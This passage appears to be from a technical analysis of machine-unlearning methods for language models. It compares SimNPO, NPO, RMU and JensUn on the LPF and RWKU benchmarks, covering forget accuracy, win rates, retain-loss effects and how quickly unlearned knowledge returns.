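The strongest evidence that SimNPO damages a model comes from tests on harmless facts learned in pretraining. *Unlearning That Lasts* introduces a dataset called Less Prominent Facts (LPF) about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. It has 100 questions to forget and 500 about related events, split into 400 for training and 100 for testing. The answers are names, dates and places, so they are hard to guess.

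The researchers also used RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about famous people, and unlearned ten people at once. Its forget set consists of paragraphs rather than questions.

An LPF fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 paraphrases of the question, both when each is asked alone and when it follows three unrelated worked examples. A language model judges the answers. This test is much stricter than WMDP's multiple-choice format. On LPF, it raised measured accuracy after unlearning by up to 43 points compared with asking each question once. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, since the original model's accuracy also rose, by 31 points.

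The main measure of utility is a win rate. A judge compares the unlearned model's answers to general requests with the original model's, and a tie counts as half a win. A score of 0.50 therefore means no loss of quality. The table gives results for LPF with ten epochs of training and for RWKU's question-and-answer test.

| Task and model | Method | Worst-case accuracy, forget set (%) | Accuracy, retained facts (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate |
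|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, Llama-3.2-3B | Before unlearning | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| | NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| | SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 0.10 |
| | RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| LPF, Phi-3 Mini | Before unlearning | 82.0 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 0.50 |
| | NPO | 1.0 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 0.31 |
| | SimNPO | 45.0 | 69.0 | 58.2 | 0.06 |
| | RMU | 43.0 | 74.5 | 62.5 | 0.47 |
| RWKU, Phi-3 Mini | Before unlearning | 78.6 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 0.50 |
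| | NPO | 50.4 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 0.48 |
| | SimNPO | 42.7 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 0.47 |

On LPF, SimNPO forgot less than NPO and gave much worse general answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate was 0.05, compared with 0.40 for RMU at the same forget accuracy of 18%. The researchers use the 3B model's results to support their claim that SimNPO drifts from the original model.

NPO and SimNPO each lowered the 3B model's MMLU score by only about two points, but its win rate fell to 0.27 under NPO and 0.10 under SimNPO. A model can still rank four options correctly when its written answers have become poor. The WMDP comparisons measure utility only with MMLU, so they could miss a similar difference between the two methods.

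The RWKU results don't fit the drift explanation. SimNPO made the model forget more than NPO did, preserved more of the retained facts and had almost the same win rate. The two methods used different retain sets in this test, which limits the comparison, but SimNPO clearly doesn't have to ruin a model's general answers.

The gap in win rate also disappeared on LPF when the researchers trained for 60 epochs on the original questions instead of ten epochs on paraphrases. NPO and SimNPO both scored 0.12, but they failed in different ways. NPO answered only 14.1% of the retained test questions, compared with 45.4% for SimNPO, while 3% of the forget set remained recoverable after NPO and 29% after SimNPO.

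A comparison at similar levels of forgetting favours NPO more. In the same 60-epoch set-up, a higher learning rate lowered SimNPO's forget accuracy to 8%, but it also lowered the MMLU score to 46.4 and the win rate to 0.01. With a lower learning rate, NPO reached 11% forget accuracy with an MMLU score of 57.8 and a win rate of 0.15. Neither model would be useful for general requests.

### The retain loss as a cause of drift

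Another possible explanation for SimNPO's low win rate on LPF is the training settings used there. The retain loss had eight times the weight of the forget loss under SimNPO, but the two had equal weight under NPO. SimNPO's learning rate was also about twice NPO's. The retain answers are a word or a few words long, so heavy training on them could teach the model to answer everything briefly.

The model trained with SimNPO overfit the retain set, memorizing the answers in its retain loss while losing related facts. After 60 epochs, accuracy on the 400 questions used in training had risen from 52.6% to 70.2%, while accuracy on the 100 test questions had fallen from 60.1% to 45.4%.

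One sample answer also fits this explanation. Asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of *The Shining*, the SimNPO model replied with an accurate but plain sentence, which the judge scored 5 out of 10. The original model's longer and funnier answer got 9. The NPO model repeated the film's title. The SimNPO model's short, dull answer is a different kind of damage from gibberish, though we can't tell from one prompt how common it is.

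On RWKU, SimNPO's retain set consisted of text about other people rather than short answers, and the retain loss had only an eighth of the forget loss's weight. If the missing reference model were the main cause of drift, the weaker retain loss should have made the drift worse, but SimNPO's win rate stayed at 0.47. Measuring answer lengths, or repeating the LPF runs with longer retain answers, would help distinguish the two explanations.

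### Facts the model only half knows

SimNPO's fixed reference level causes a further problem on LPF. The level works best when the original model gives forget answers a probability near 1, as on TOFU. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports an average log-likelihood of −1.78 per token for the LPF answers under Llama-3.2-3B, or an average token probability of about 0.17. This is close to the 0.15 average that the retrained model gives TOFU's Forget05 answers.

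At β = 2.5, SimNPO's smoothing factor for a token probability of 0.17 is about 0.02. A typical LPF answer would therefore start training with almost no weight, as if it were already nearly forgotten, whereas NPO would start every answer at full weight. Multiplying SimNPO's factor by the forget loss's weight of 0.125 gives about 0.003, even before dividing by length, so most of the training signal would come from the retain set.

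This would explain why SimNPO left so many facts recoverable while overfitting its retain set. The average hides differences between answers, though, and those the model knows confidently would start with larger weights. The larger β of 4.5 in the released Forget10 model would make the starting factor even smaller, about 0.0007.

The scientific papers in WMDP pose the same difficulty, because a pretrained model has rarely memorized them. With a large β, SimNPO barely starts to unlearn text that the model only partly knows. A small β, such as the 0.1 in the released WMDP settings, avoids this problem but brings SimNPO close to length-weighted gradient ascent, so it barely slows unlearning down.

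NPO doesn't have this starting problem, which is an advantage of using a reference model when unlearning pretraining knowledge. The advantage can't be seen on TOFU because the models there have memorized nearly every answer in the forget set.

### What the reference anchors

In NPO, the reference model weakens the push away from the model's original behaviour, but nothing in the forget loss pulls the model back. The reference model therefore doesn't anchor unlearning to the original behaviour, though that is the argument for keeping it.

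SimNPO also shrinks its forget gradient as the text becomes less likely, but it measures that likelihood against a fixed level. On half-known text with a large β, the gradient is already reduced at the start, so SimNPO's forget loss should cause less drift than NPO's. With a small β, the reduction is weak and gives little protection against drift. Removing the reference model doesn't by itself determine how far the model will drift.

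The retain loss can use the original model as a reference, penalizing departures from its predictions on retained text. Changing NPO's retain loss to this form nearly doubled retained knowledge on MUSE Books. On LPF, the methods that used the ordinary training loss on retained answers had low win rates of 0.22 (gradient difference), 0.27 (NPO) and 0.10 (SimNPO).

RMU, which compares internal representations with the original model's, scored 0.37. A method that compares predictions using KL divergence scored 0.36. JensUn, the paper's own method, uses the related Jensen-Shannon divergence. It scored 0.48 and left no forget questions recoverable.

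These methods also have different forget losses, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the retain loss. JensUn, for example, trains the model towards the reply "No idea" instead of just making the correct answer less likely. Its forget gradient starts small, because the original model gives that reply little probability and the divergence is almost flat there. The researchers argue that this gives the retain loss time to respond.

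Tests of SimNPO without a retain loss, such as those in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, can't settle how it compares with NPO either. A direct test would add the same KL retain loss to NPO and SimNPO, tune both, and compare their win rates at equal forgetting.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

Batorski and Swoboda also tested whether the Llama 3 models could recover hazardous knowledge. They fine-tuned each one for 1,000 steps on a fifth of the WMDP forget set and measured accuracy on the biology questions during training. The NPO and SimNPO models recovered quickly, while the model unlearned with the loss found by their own search resisted recovery for roughly 800 steps. By the end, all three had similar accuracy.

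They conclude that their loss removes knowledge more thoroughly, but the eventual convergence makes this uncertain. The relearning texts are also about biosecurity, so some of the gain could come from new learning rather than recovery. Running the same fine-tuning on a model that never had the knowledge would distinguish the two, but no such model exists for WMDP.

On LPF, researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by fine-tuning the unlearned model on unrelated facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, this fine-tuning raised worst-case accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2% to 51% for gradient difference, but only from 12% to 14% for RMU. Accuracy rose from 15% to 58% for NPO combined with a technique meant to resist relearning, although the researchers say they could not get that method to work well on LPF. They did not run the test on SimNPO, so it remains unclear whether dropping the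 reference model makes pretraining knowledge easier or harder to recover.
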